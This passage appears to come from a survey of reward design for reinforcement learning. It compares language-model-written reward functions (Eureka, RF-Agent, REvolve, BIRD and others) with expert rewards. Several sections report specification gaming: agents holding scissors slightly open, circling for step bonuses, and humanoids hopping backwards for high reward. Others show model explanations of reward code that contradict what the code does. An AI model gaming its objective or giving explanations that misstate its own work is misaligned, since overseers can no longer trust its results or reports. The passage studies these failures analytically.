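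Dierkes and colleagues recommend searching for the reward weights and the learner's settings together, as Booth and colleagues also suggest. With SAC on the humanoid task, where the score is the distance walked, the median was 3,273 before tuning, 5,284 after tuning the reward alone, 4,881 after tuning the settings alone and 6,033 after tuning both. Joint search doesn't make the reward more portable, though, and Dierkes and colleagues warn that users must keep each set of weights with the settings found alongside it.

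### Defining the reward twice

Booth and colleagues propose that practitioners define two reward functions. The first specifies the problem and stays fixed, while the designer may tune the second, along with the learning rate, to help a particular learner. Their paper compares this to the discount factor, which can have one value in the problem statement and another in the learner.

The idea of separating the two roles is older. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, train agents on a task reward plus a learned bonus and judge the bonus by how much task reward the agents then collect. Booth and colleagues add a practical rule that handles reuse and comparison well. Someone who inherits a project can keep the problem statement and retune the aid. Researchers comparing two algorithms can give each its own tuned reward and score both on the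 same fixed measure. They would need to tune each one with similar effort, or the comparison would favor whichever algorithm was tuned more.

The proposal works only if the designer can write the first definition, which is easy in Hungry-Thirsty but often hard elsewhere. Seo and colleagues judged their humanoid's gait by eye, and suggest that the standard measure, total reward per episode, may not show whether a policy is useful in practice.

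Keeping two definitions also doesn't change what the agent learns, because training still maximises the tuning aid. An invalid aid therefore remains a risk in any untested layout.

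## Language models that write reward code, compared with human experts

Most of the automated searches described so far chose numbers for a formula written by a person, or built a formula from parts a person had supplied. A language model can write the whole formula. In a robot simulator, a reward function is usually a few dozen lines of Python, so a model that can program can produce many versions in minutes. Ma and colleagues built Eureka on this idea in 2023 and compared its rewards with ones that robotics researchers had written for the same tasks.

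### How Eureka works

The language model in the main experiments was GPT-4, with no extra training. One search runs as follows:

1. The system gives the model a short task description, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot can observe. It leaves out any existing reward.
2. The model writes 16 reward functions independently. Each must return the value of every component as well as the total.
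3. PPO trains one policy on each reward function that runs without errors.
4. The system scores the policies on the task metric and picks the reward function that produced the best one.
5. It summarises that training run in text, listing the value of each reward component and of the task metric at regular points.
6. The model reads the reward function and the summary, then writes 16 revised versions.

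For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round, for a total of 400. Each search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

The summary comes with general advice that the model should rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training, because the learner probably can't improve it as written. When Ma and colleagues reported only the task metric to the model, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 candidates also beat a single round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts.

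### One reward before and after revision

In the humanoid task, the best reward from the second round of one search was

R = exp(v) + exp(h)

where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. The summary showed the speed term growing from about 1 to more than 200 during training while the height term stayed near 3.3. The model concluded that the height term was having little effect and wrote a new version:

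R = exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(a/5)

Here *a* is the size of the robot's motor commands, so the last term penalises effort. The task metric, which measures forward speed, rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

Speed still matters far more than torso height under the second reward, but height now has some influence. Under the first reward, speeding up from 5 to 5.5 adds about 96 and raising the torso from 1.2 to 1.3 adds 0.35, a ratio of roughly 275 to 1. Under the second, the same changes add 0.29 and 0.011, or about 25 to 1.

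The model's explanations of its reward code are not always right. In a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, the model added a term that it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. But the penalty is close to 1 just above the speed limit of 5 and less than 0.01 at a speed of 5.5, so an object that spins much too fast receives almost no penalty. The task metric still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The search selects rewards by their scores, so it can keep a formula that does not match the model's explanation.

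### The result on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as balancing a pole, running or opening a drawer. The other 20 required a pair of five-fingered hands to perform tasks such as pouring from a kettle, unscrewing a bottle cap or catching an object. They compared Eureka's reward functions with those the designers had published with the tasks.

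For each final reward, the researchers trained five new policies and averaged the best task metric each reached. They report that Eureka outperformed the expert reward on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent.

The first figure appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the expert on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which makes 24 of 29, or 83 per cent.

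The second figure uses this score:

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the task metric. A score of 0 means doing no better than the sparse reward, and 1 means doing as well as the expert's reward. Eureka averaged 1.52. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit is sensible because one Eureka reward for the drawer task scored 11.98, which would have dominated the average. The lower limit favours Eureka because a searched reward that did worse than the sparse one counts as 0.

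Ma and colleagues also used a Eureka reward to train a simulated hand to spin a pen repeatedly, which they say nobody had achieved before. Even with this reward, a policy trained on spinning from the start could not complete one cycle, so they first trained the policy to turn the pen to random orientations.

### Advantages on each side

The learner's settings favoured the experts' rewards, and Ma and colleagues suspect that this made training less smooth with Eureka's.

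Eureka had other, larger advantages. It could try about 400 candidates per task and check each one against the same task metric used for the final comparison, and its final result came from the best of five searches. Retraining the winning reward five times reduces the role of luck in the final score, but it doesn't remove the advantage of so many attempts.

Nobody recorded how many attempts the experts made. The published code for one task, pushing blocks, contains many disabled reward terms, which suggests some trial and error. But the designers were building a benchmark and may not have been trying to get the highest score on every task. The expert reward for pouring from the kettle succeeded only 11 per cent of the time, and a designer competing with Eureka would probably have kept working on it.

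The experts may also have wanted things that the task metric does not measure. The humanoid's metric measures only speed, while the standard human-written reward also includes penalties for energy use and for pushing joints to their limits. A designer who accepts a slower run to protect the joints scores lower in this comparison.

On average, Eureka's rewards started out worse than the experts' and overtook them only after revision. The 83 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that a large search can beat published rewards on a given metric, but it does little to show that GPT-4 understood reward design better than the experts did. A fairer comparison would have given the experts 400 trials as well, or used an ordinary search to tune the numbers in their formulas.

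### Searched rewards that look unlike human ones

Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka was rediscovering the experts' rewards. They took the steps an agent experienced while training on a Eureka reward, scored each step with both the Eureka reward and the human reward, and correlated the two sets of scores. Most correlations were weak, a few were negative, and they tended to be lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from the best possible on harder tasks, which leaves more room for a different reward to do better. They also say that Eureka can find design principles that run counter to human intuition.

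A negative correlation is weaker evidence of a new principle than it sounds, because two rewards can correlate negatively while encouraging the same behaviour. Suppose an arm starts 10 cm from a target and slows down as it approaches, so that it is 6, 3, 1 and 0 cm away after successive steps. A reward equal to minus the distance gives −6, −3, −1 and 0, while a reward equal to the distance covered in each step gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both encourage the arm to reach the target, but their correlation over these four steps is −0.98.

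Ma and colleagues print two very different rewards that had negative correlations. The drawer reward, with a correlation of −0.30, is easy to understand. It includes the term exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. This term is about 2,400 at the point that counts as success, while the two terms for reaching and grasping the handle cannot exceed 1 each, so the agent has a strong reason to finish the task instead of just holding the handle.

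The other reward, for turning an object in a hand, looks more like a mistake that happened to work. The simulator records an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs describes the same orientation. The object is therefore correctly turned whether its numbers are identical to the goal's or exactly opposite, but the orientation term is 1.65 when they are opposite and only 1 when they are identical, the same as for an object half a turn away. This reward still scored 1.45 on the normalised scale.

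The trend with difficulty has other possible explanations. Harder tasks involve more variables, so two sensible rewards can differ in more ways. The easier tasks are also more common in published research, and GPT-4's training data may have included similar rewards written by humans, which could explain why its rewards resemble human ones on those tasks.

### Do people choose the right variables but combine them badly?

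Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka starting from the expert's reward instead of the model's first attempt. They tested several two-handed tasks, including some where the expert's reward was good and some where it was poor, and on every one the result beat both the expert's reward and Eureka's search from scratch. They infer that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. They argue that choosing variables takes mostly common sense, while combining them takes specialised experience with reinforcement learning.

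The kettle task is a good illustration. One hand must hold the kettle, the other must hold a bucket, and the spout must come close to the bucket. The expert wrote

R = 1 + U − r − l

where r and l are the total distances from each hand's fingertips to its handle. The pouring term U is 0.5 − 2d when both r and l are below 0.7, and zero otherwise, with d the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle. When d is more than 0.25, U is negative, so the agent loses reward at the moment both hands get into position. In training, l averaged 0.88, which means that the hand holding the bucket usually stayed outside the limit.

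Eureka's revision kept the same variables but changed the pouring term to 1 − 2d, multiplied it by five and reduced the influence of the hand distances. With these changes, the agent gains from getting both hands into position whenever d is below 0.5. The success rate rose from 11 to 91 per cent. The expert had identified all the variables that mattered but got the sizes of the reward terms wrong, as participant P23 did in Hungry-Thirsty.

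For a catching task, the expert's reward was exp(−10d − 0.2θ), where d is the object's distance from its target position and θ is its rotation error. Eureka changed this to exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ), and the success rate rose from 33 to 64 per cent. In the model's output, the stated purpose of the change was to make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but halving the coefficient of θ made it less sensitive. The improvement therefore did not come from sound reasoning about how to combine the variables, and more likely came from trying many versions and keeping the best.

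That suggests a different reading of the experiment, that the experts had enough skill but had done too little testing. Both revisions mostly changed constants and weights, and an ordinary numerical search such as AutoRL could have tried similar changes.

Another possible explanation is the head start, since any search may do better when it begins from a reward that partly works. A human reward contains formulas, thresholds and signs as well as a list of variables. Ma and colleagues did not run the comparisons that would distinguish these explanations, such as giving Eureka only the expert's list of variables, or starting it from a machine-written reward of similar quality.

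Before the search began, the simulator's programmers had also narrowed the choice of variables by deciding which quantities to expose, such as the positions of fingertips and handles. Eureka chose from those, so the experiment doesn't compare people with models at finding relevant variables in an unprepared environment.

Other evidence supports the claim that combining the variables is the difficult part. In Hungry-Thirsty, Booth and colleagues gave the experts both variables, and many still wrote rewards that failed. Ma and colleagues also tested an earlier method, Language to Rewards, in which a model fills in a template using reward terms prepared by people. They based most of these terms on those in the experts' rewards and weighted them equally. The resulting rewards did about as well as the experts' on simple tasks but much worse on complicated ones. This method did not revise its rewards,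 but Eureka beat it even in the first round, before making any revisions.

Language models also seem to have difficulty weighting reward terms. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate choosing the terms from weighting them. Their system keeps a pool of reward modules, each covering one aspect of a task, and builds every reward as a weighted sum of these modules. They say that weights chosen by the model alone are inconsistent from one round to the next, so they combine the model's judgement with a measurement of how closely each module's reward tracked the task metric during training. If every new version falls too far below the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool. On 17 tasks, they report gains of 25.2 per cent in locomotion and 6.6 per cent in manipulation over the strongest earlier methods.

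Most plausibly, people supply a good list of variables and repeated testing supplies the sizes. The experiment does not show that a language model is better than a person at setting the sizes without testing.

### A slower runner that people preferred

All of these comparisons depend on the task metric capturing what people want. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments when training a humanoid to run. The model wrote only one reward per round, and the person watched the trained robot and described in everyday language what was wrong.

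The first robot jumped forwards from a squat. After the person asked for running, the next one alternated its legs but kept its torso low, like a duck. The third hopped on one foot. The model's fourth reward left out an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked the model to put it back.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had not worked on the project two videos in random order, one of the resulting robot and one of the robot trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the robot shaped by comments, although it ran slightly slower.

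The test shows that a reward can score higher on the metric while producing behaviour that people like less, but one pair of robots and 20 viewers are too few to show how often this happens. The person needed only five rewards and four comments. They contributed by recognising bad behaviour when they saw it, which is the ability that the trajectory tests rely on.

### Tree search with a smaller budget

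Later work has tried to get more from fewer candidates. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises the search as a tree in which each node holds a reward function and its training results. Eureka revises only the best reward from the previous round, but RF-Agent can return to any branch. It chooses based on how well the rewards on a branch have scored, how rarely the search has tried that branch, and the model's estimate of whether the reward could produce expert behaviour. The last two matter less as the search goes on.

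RF-Agent then prompts the model for one of five kinds of revision: changing a reward's structure, adjusting its weights, borrowing terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, drawing on the sequence of revisions that led to it, or writing a deliberately different reward.

Gao and colleagues gave each method 80 candidates per task on seven of the standard tasks, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The table shows four of the tasks and averages on the normalised scale. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

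| Task | Expert | Eureka, small model | RF-Agent, small model | Eureka, large model | RF-Agent, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 6.75 | 4.87 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid running | 5.89 | 3.29 | 5.91 | 5.44 | 6.37 |
| Turning an object in one hand | 8.56 | 10.81 | 13.13 | 12.27 | 14.09 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Average, seven tasks | 1 | 0.63 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.68 |
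| Average without the drawer | 1 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.34 |

The drawer task inflates the averages. The expert's reward scored 0.11 there and the sparse reward 0.04, so the normalised score divides every gain by 0.07. Without that task, RF-Agent's lead over the experts falls from 168 to 34 per cent with the larger model. RF-Agent still outperforms both the experts and Eureka.

With this smaller budget, Eureka falls short of the experts on both running tasks, even with the larger model. Ma and colleagues reported results at least as good as the experts' on those tasks, but they used a different model and took the best of five searches.

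Gao and colleagues also tested ten two-handed tasks with GPT-4o-mini and up to 512 candidates. They divided the tasks into those where the expert's reward usually succeeded and those where it usually failed. In the first group, Eureka reached less than half of the expert's success rate on stacking blocks, opening a bottle and putting an object in a bucket, while RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the experts. In the second group, all the automated methods did well. Grouping tasks by the experts' scores partly guarantees this pattern, because it puts the tasks where the experts happened to do well in one group. Still, the result shows that how automated methods compare with experts can depend heavily on which tasks the researchers choose.

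### Ten searches for the same reward

The best of several searches may also be a poor guide to what one search will produce. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times on each of five tasks. LEARN-Opt is given only a written description and writes its own metrics. It creates three analysers that each rank the candidate reward functions by their own metric, then selects the candidate with the most votes.

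Cardenoso and Caarls trained policies on each final reward, using four random seeds that the search had not used. A seed fixes the chance events in a training run. They then scored the policies on human-written metrics.

| Task and measure | Hand-written reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
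| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Drawer, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Pole, tilt error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |

The average search did worse than the hand-written reward on all five tasks with both systems. The best of ten searches beat it on four tasks with each system, though often by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best reward using the same scores that the table reports, so some of its lead is probably luck.

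These results don't contradict the ones from 2023, because these searches were much weaker. Each used gpt-4.1-nano, a small and inexpensive model, and generated 40 candidates. Eureka also had trouble with the drawer because the simulator code it received omitted information the task required. But a single small search will probably produce a worse reward than the one an expert has already written.

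Giving LEARN-Opt the human-written metrics made its results on several tasks better and more consistent. On the ant task, with the seed used during the search, the average speed rose from 6.27 to 8.12 and the standard deviation fell from 2.40 to 0.42. With new seeds, the average was only 7.01, about the same as with the hand-written reward. Rewards can therefore overfit to a particular random seed as well as to a particular learner.

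### Useless rewards and gamed rewards

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted two kinds of failure among the rewards that Eureka and URDP generated for the 20 two-handed tasks. URDP is a later search method that adjusts the reward's numbers with statistical optimisation. Some rewards gave no useful signal, so both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero. Others led to specification gaming, in which the agent earned a high reward while failing the task.

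| Method | No useful signal | Gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In one case, the agent gamed the model's reward for having a pair of scissors open. It held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward without opening them properly. In another case, the model wrote a useless reward that included a pot's upward speed. The speed changed too erratically for the agent to learn from it, even though it seems relevant to lifting a pot.

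The rates describe generated rewards, not necessarily the ones a search selects. If the task metric is sound, a gamed reward produces a low success rate and the search drops it, so the main harm is wasted training. The risk is greater if someone uses a generated reward without testing it, or if the agent can also game the metric. Yang and colleagues give no comparable rates for human-written rewards. More than half of the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study submitted invalid rewards, but that figure measures something different, because an invalid reward counts as gamed here only if a trained agent exploits it.

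Yang and colleagues trained agents on 14 of the tasks with many different weightings of the reward terms, and used the results to build a graph of which variables influence success. They gave the graph to a language model to help it choose variables, and told it to leave out any variable without a path to success. On the six remaining tasks, agents trained with the model's rewards had an average success rate of 85 per cent, without any revision of the rewards. When the model had to infer the graph from the task description, the success rate fell to 9 per cent.

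This result casts some doubt on the idea that choosing variables is mostly common sense, because the model needed experimental data to identify which relevant-sounding variables make poor rewards. Yang and colleagues did not ask people to guess the graph, so it is unknown whether people would do better than the model.

The same paper tests reward functions on trajectories from a real robot. For each of three tasks, the researchers recorded 25 successful and 25 failed attempts under human control, then checked how often a reward function gave a successful attempt a higher average reward than a failed one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Reward functions that the model wrote without the graph were right 62.5, 47.9 and 51.3 per cent of the time. With the graph, the figures were 99.6, 95.3 and 94.5 per cent.

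### Failures in grid tasks

The model's mistakes can resemble those of experts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In one case, the model added a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Much like the agent on the bicycle, the agent went in circles collecting this reward, and it succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. The study calls this reward flooding. The model also misread the software, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the software completely.

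The study's main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and compared five conditions over ten seeds. The table below shows four of them. The fifth, a general-purpose bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, did worse than no added reward on all five tasks in the table, though the researchers had not tuned its size for each task. In the revised condition, the model could rewrite its reward up to three times after short test runs. Automatic checks looked for warning signs such as a high reward with few successes. The designers of the hand-written rewards had tuned the sizes of the bonuses.

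| Task | No added reward | Hand-written | Model's first attempt | Model's revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal, large grid | 2.3% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Finding a key in a corridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Key, door and box | 0.1% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Moving through four rooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

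Neither the hand-written rewards nor the model's were consistently better. On the first task, the hand-written reward worked every time, while the model's first attempts were unreliable. Almost all of the variation in their results came from which reward the model wrote, rather than chance in training. On the corridor task, the revised rewards did far better than the hand-written ones, but a repeat with five seeds reached only 55.2 per cent. On the last two tasks, the sparse reward had the highest average, so people and the model had both added shaping that the agent did not need.

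The gains from revision also depend partly on human knowledge. The researchers included a list of common reward mistakes in the revision prompt, along with an automatic diagnosis of what had gone wrong. When they removed both, leaving only the numerical results and a request to improve the reward, success in the corridor fell from 86.7 to 11.5 per cent. When they restored only the list, success rose to 70.7 per cent. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

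In a stricter test, the researchers gave the model the same list and a full description of the software before its first attempt. They tested Haiku 4.5 and two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on two tasks. After correction for multiple comparisons, revision made no statistically clear difference for any of the six combinations of model and task. A simpler method, which generated and compared several candidates using four model calls and the same number of training episodes, was also competitive.

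## What people still supply when the search is automated

Eureka writes the reward functions that train the agent, but a person still writes the task metric that grades the result. How much this helps depends on whether a task metric is easier to get right than a reward function.

### Moving the specification problem

A general argument holds that search moves the problem of specifying a goal without removing it:

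1. A search generates many candidate rewards and keeps only some, so it needs a search signal to rank them.
2. The signal comes from a written task metric, a person's judgement or a model's judgement.
3. Each of these can be wrong. A metric may omit something that matters, and a person or a model may misjudge what happened.
4. The search keeps the candidates that rank highest, including any that rank highly because of an error in the signal.
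5. Somebody therefore still has to specify the goal, by writing the metric or by choosing the judges and telling them what to look for. A mistake there carries through to the final reward.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate makes errors in the task metric more harmful. Suppose a search trains 80 candidates. Eight behave well and score 0.9 on the metric, two exploit a flaw in it and score 1.0, and the rest fail. A random choice would select one of the two that exploit the flaw 2.5 per cent of the time, but the search selects one of them every time.

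Some automated methods do not rank candidate rewards. CARD, described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, writes one reward per round and revises it using training curves, success rates and example trajectories. Somebody still has to define success, so the argument applies to CARD with little change.

Automated search moves the design problem from the reward function to the task metric, which makes it much easier for tasks with a clear test of success. A task metric only has to grade finished behaviour, so it can ignore whether an untrained agent could learn from it. For example, a check that a robot held a cube for two seconds is easy to write, even though it would make a poor reward.

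Driving has no obvious test of success. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma in which anyone who could write a good metric for such a task could arguably write a good reward just as easily. The paper's own driving metric gives the top score for staying between 8 and 11.5 metres per second and within half a metre of the planned route, and it penalises collisions. Somebody had to choose each of those numbers, and the metric ignores passenger comfort.

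Hazra and colleagues reply that people can recognise good driving even if they can't define it. If so, a search could use their judgement directly.

### People as the search signal

In REvolve, as in Eureka, GPT-4 writes the reward code. It produces 16 new rewards in each round by changing one component of an existing reward or combining components from two. The system trains a policy on each reward, and ten people each compare 20 pairs of video clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better clip and tick boxes to show what was satisfactory and what needs work. GPT-4 receives these comments when it revises the reward.

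The system turns the choices into scores using the Elo method from chess. Every reward starts at 1,500. When reward A meets reward B, the method first calculates the result it expects from their current scores:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A's score then changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. When two rewards have equal scores, E is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. A reward at 1,600 gains about 8 points for beating one at 1,400, but drops about 24 if it loses.

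Eureka revises only the best reward from each round. REvolve instead divides its rewards into 13 groups that develop mostly separately, and keeps a new reward if it scores at least the average for its group, so a mediocre reward with one good component can still contribute to a later one.

Hazra and colleagues tested the method on driving, running with a humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand. They also ran versions of REvolve and Eureka with and without human judgement. The automatic versions used a hand-written metric and training statistics instead. New evaluators then compared the best policy from each method:

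| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person driving in the simulator | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with human judgement | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human judgement | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

By the Elo formula, the driving scores imply that people would prefer REvolve's policy to the one trained on the expert's reward about 74 per cent of the time, and to the automatic version's policy about 57 per cent of the time.

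More surprisingly, the search guided by people also did better on the hand-written metrics, even though the automatic search had used those metrics to choose its rewards. This supports the claim that people can guide a search without a written metric. But the people also told GPT-4 what was wrong with each policy, so the advantage may have come more from their comments than from their rankings. The experiments used only two random seeds.

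The method takes a lot of human time. A full search has seven rounds of 200 comparisons each. In the driving task, each round of training took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, so the evaluators would have to keep returning for about two weeks.

### A model that ranks and a person who comments

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to reduce the human work to a few comments. They wanted an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that would win races while obeying the rules of motor sport and behaving in a sporting way. They gave their system a one-sentence description of this goal and no task metric. Each run had four rounds, with these steps:

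1. A language model writes ten reward functions.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with preferences from earlier rounds, as measured by the trajectory alignment coefficient.
3. The system trains an agent on each of the five for a fifth of the normal training time.
4. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, compares every pair of agents. It describes their driving in 15-second clips, and a language model reads the descriptions and picks the better agent.
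5. A person watches the top-ranked agent and comments on its driving, and the language model revises the reward.

The researchers then trained an agent for the full training time on the reward from the last round. They compared this agent with GT Sophy, a Sony agent that has beaten top human players and was trained on a reward that experts refined over a long period. In each race, the tested agent started last, behind 19 other cars.

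Sportsmanship is hard to measure, so the researchers limited how long an agent could spend touching other cars and how long it could spend off the track. They added the off-track limit because some agents had gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. They trained GT Sophy five times and set each limit at the worst result from those runs. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

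| Measure | Full system | One reward per round, with human comments | Full system, with a model's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Final agents that beat GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance from the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy finished an average of 318 metres from the leader, compared with 549 metres for an expert human player. The difference between three winning agents and one could easily be chance, but the difference between ten acceptable agents and three is too large for that. A few human comments per run were therefore enough to keep the agents within the limits. However, the comments came from one of the researchers, and someone who knew less about the system might have helped less.

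The vision-language model was nearly as good as a person at ranking agents. The researchers asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents by watching videos. These judges agreed with one another on 78.5 per cent of the pairs. The model agreed with them on 74.1 per cent when it had both video and game data, 71.5 per cent with the data alone, and 63.0 per cent with video alone. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so most of the model's accuracy above chance came from the game data, which the judges never saw.

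When a model also wrote the comments, a good ranking didn't keep the agents within the limits. One reason may be that a comparison shows which agent is better, but not whether either is acceptable. If all five agents in a round bump other cars, even a perfect ranking selects one that does so. Somebody has to point out that bumping is a fault, and the model that replaced the person had instructions to describe the driving without judging it.

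The preference filter probably contributed little. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that it needed about 100 preferences to predict which reward would train the better agent, but a run collected at most 40.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Each of these studies tested its own method on its own tasks. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs different search methods under the same conditions. BIRD breaks each method down into choices about how to write, test, rank and revise rewards, and includes versions of 14 published methods.

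The main comparison covered six search methods: Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R\*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, except CARD's, which trained about a tenth as many policies. The 21 tasks came from four collections: Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects; MuJoCo, where simple bodies run, hop or balance; Assistax, where a robot helps a patient with tasks such as eating; and HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks or crawls.

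REvolve did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the other methods consistently outperformed the rest. The version of REvolve in this comparison used no human judgement, so its lead reflects how it manages its candidate reward functions.

When a search replaces a hand-written reward, the human specification can move into the signal that ranks the candidates. Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve and R\* ranked their candidates by the return that each policy earned under the benchmark's own hand-written reward function, on every collection except Meta-World. The language model never saw that function's code, but the function still determined which candidates survived. RDA was the only method that used a vision-language model to score policies. Its results were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, perhaps because success there is harder to see.

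The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- saving the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking candidates by whether they completed the task;
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

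The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects. One was adding advice on reward design to the prompt, which had helped greatly in one of the grid tasks described earlier. An uncertain result doesn't show that a choice is useless, and with 30 comparisons, one of the four successes might be luck. But researchers had proposed all of these choices expecting them to help, and most of the expected gains didn't carry over to other methods and tasks. So experts' intuitions about how to search for rewards may be as unreliable as their intuitions about the rewards themselves.

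The researchers then built their own recipe by trial and error, starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, ranks candidates with a vision-language model, has the language model explain its design before writing the code, and keeps the current reward until another one beats it. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in using the benchmark's reward as its search signal. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the researchers excluded the development tasks.

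ERA-U's result suggests that a model's judgement can replace a written metric with little loss in benchmark score. People still chose the development tasks, which options to try and when to stop. They also decided which configuration to build on when several had similar results.

### High scores for strange behaviour

To find out what the scores meant, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. The table puts the completion ratings and benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

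| Collection | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of whom had worked on the project. The correlation for Assistax could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.76. But the disagreements go in opposite directions on the last two collections and seem to have different causes.

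On HumanoidBench, the raters noticed faults that the written reward did not capture. That reward combines terms for posture, forward speed and low effort. Nine of the 67 policies in the clips earned more than 75 per cent of the reward needed to count as successful, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, including some that flailed their limbs.

To check whether the strange gaits were a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the high-scoring trained policies. The fault therefore lay in the benchmark's reward. Its designers meant it to encourage walking, but a robot could score well without walking, and any search guided by this reward may select such behaviour.

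On Assistax, it was probably the raters who missed something. The robot often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. Force is also hard to see. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. A separate Assistax reward, meant to represent patients' preferences, gave the same policy a low score.

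These results limit the claim that judging behaviour is easier than writing rewards. That claim holds when a fault is visible, as with a humanoid that hops backwards. When the fault lies in a force, a speed or a missed contact, a person watching a video may do worse than a simple formula. REvolve's evaluation has the same weakness, because the final raters saw the same kind of evidence as the people who had guided the search. Showing judges the relevant measurements would help, but somebody would have to know which ones to show.

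People also agree less about how a task should look than about whether the agent completed it. The correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, though their ratings overlapped on only about 20 clips. They agreed almost completely about the humanoids but much less about the robot arms. The results of a search that rewarded natural behaviour would therefore depend partly on who judged what was natural.

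The vision-language model's ratings were at least as close to the benchmark score as people's were on policies with low or middling scores, but on high-scoring policies its average error was about 0.42, while people's stayed near 0.23. The benchmark score is itself imperfect, so some of the ratings counted as errors may have been correct. If most were real errors, the model is least reliable near the end of a successful search, when it has to choose between good policies. It also scored clips in which the camera view hid the outcome, which people discovered only by inspecting the videos.

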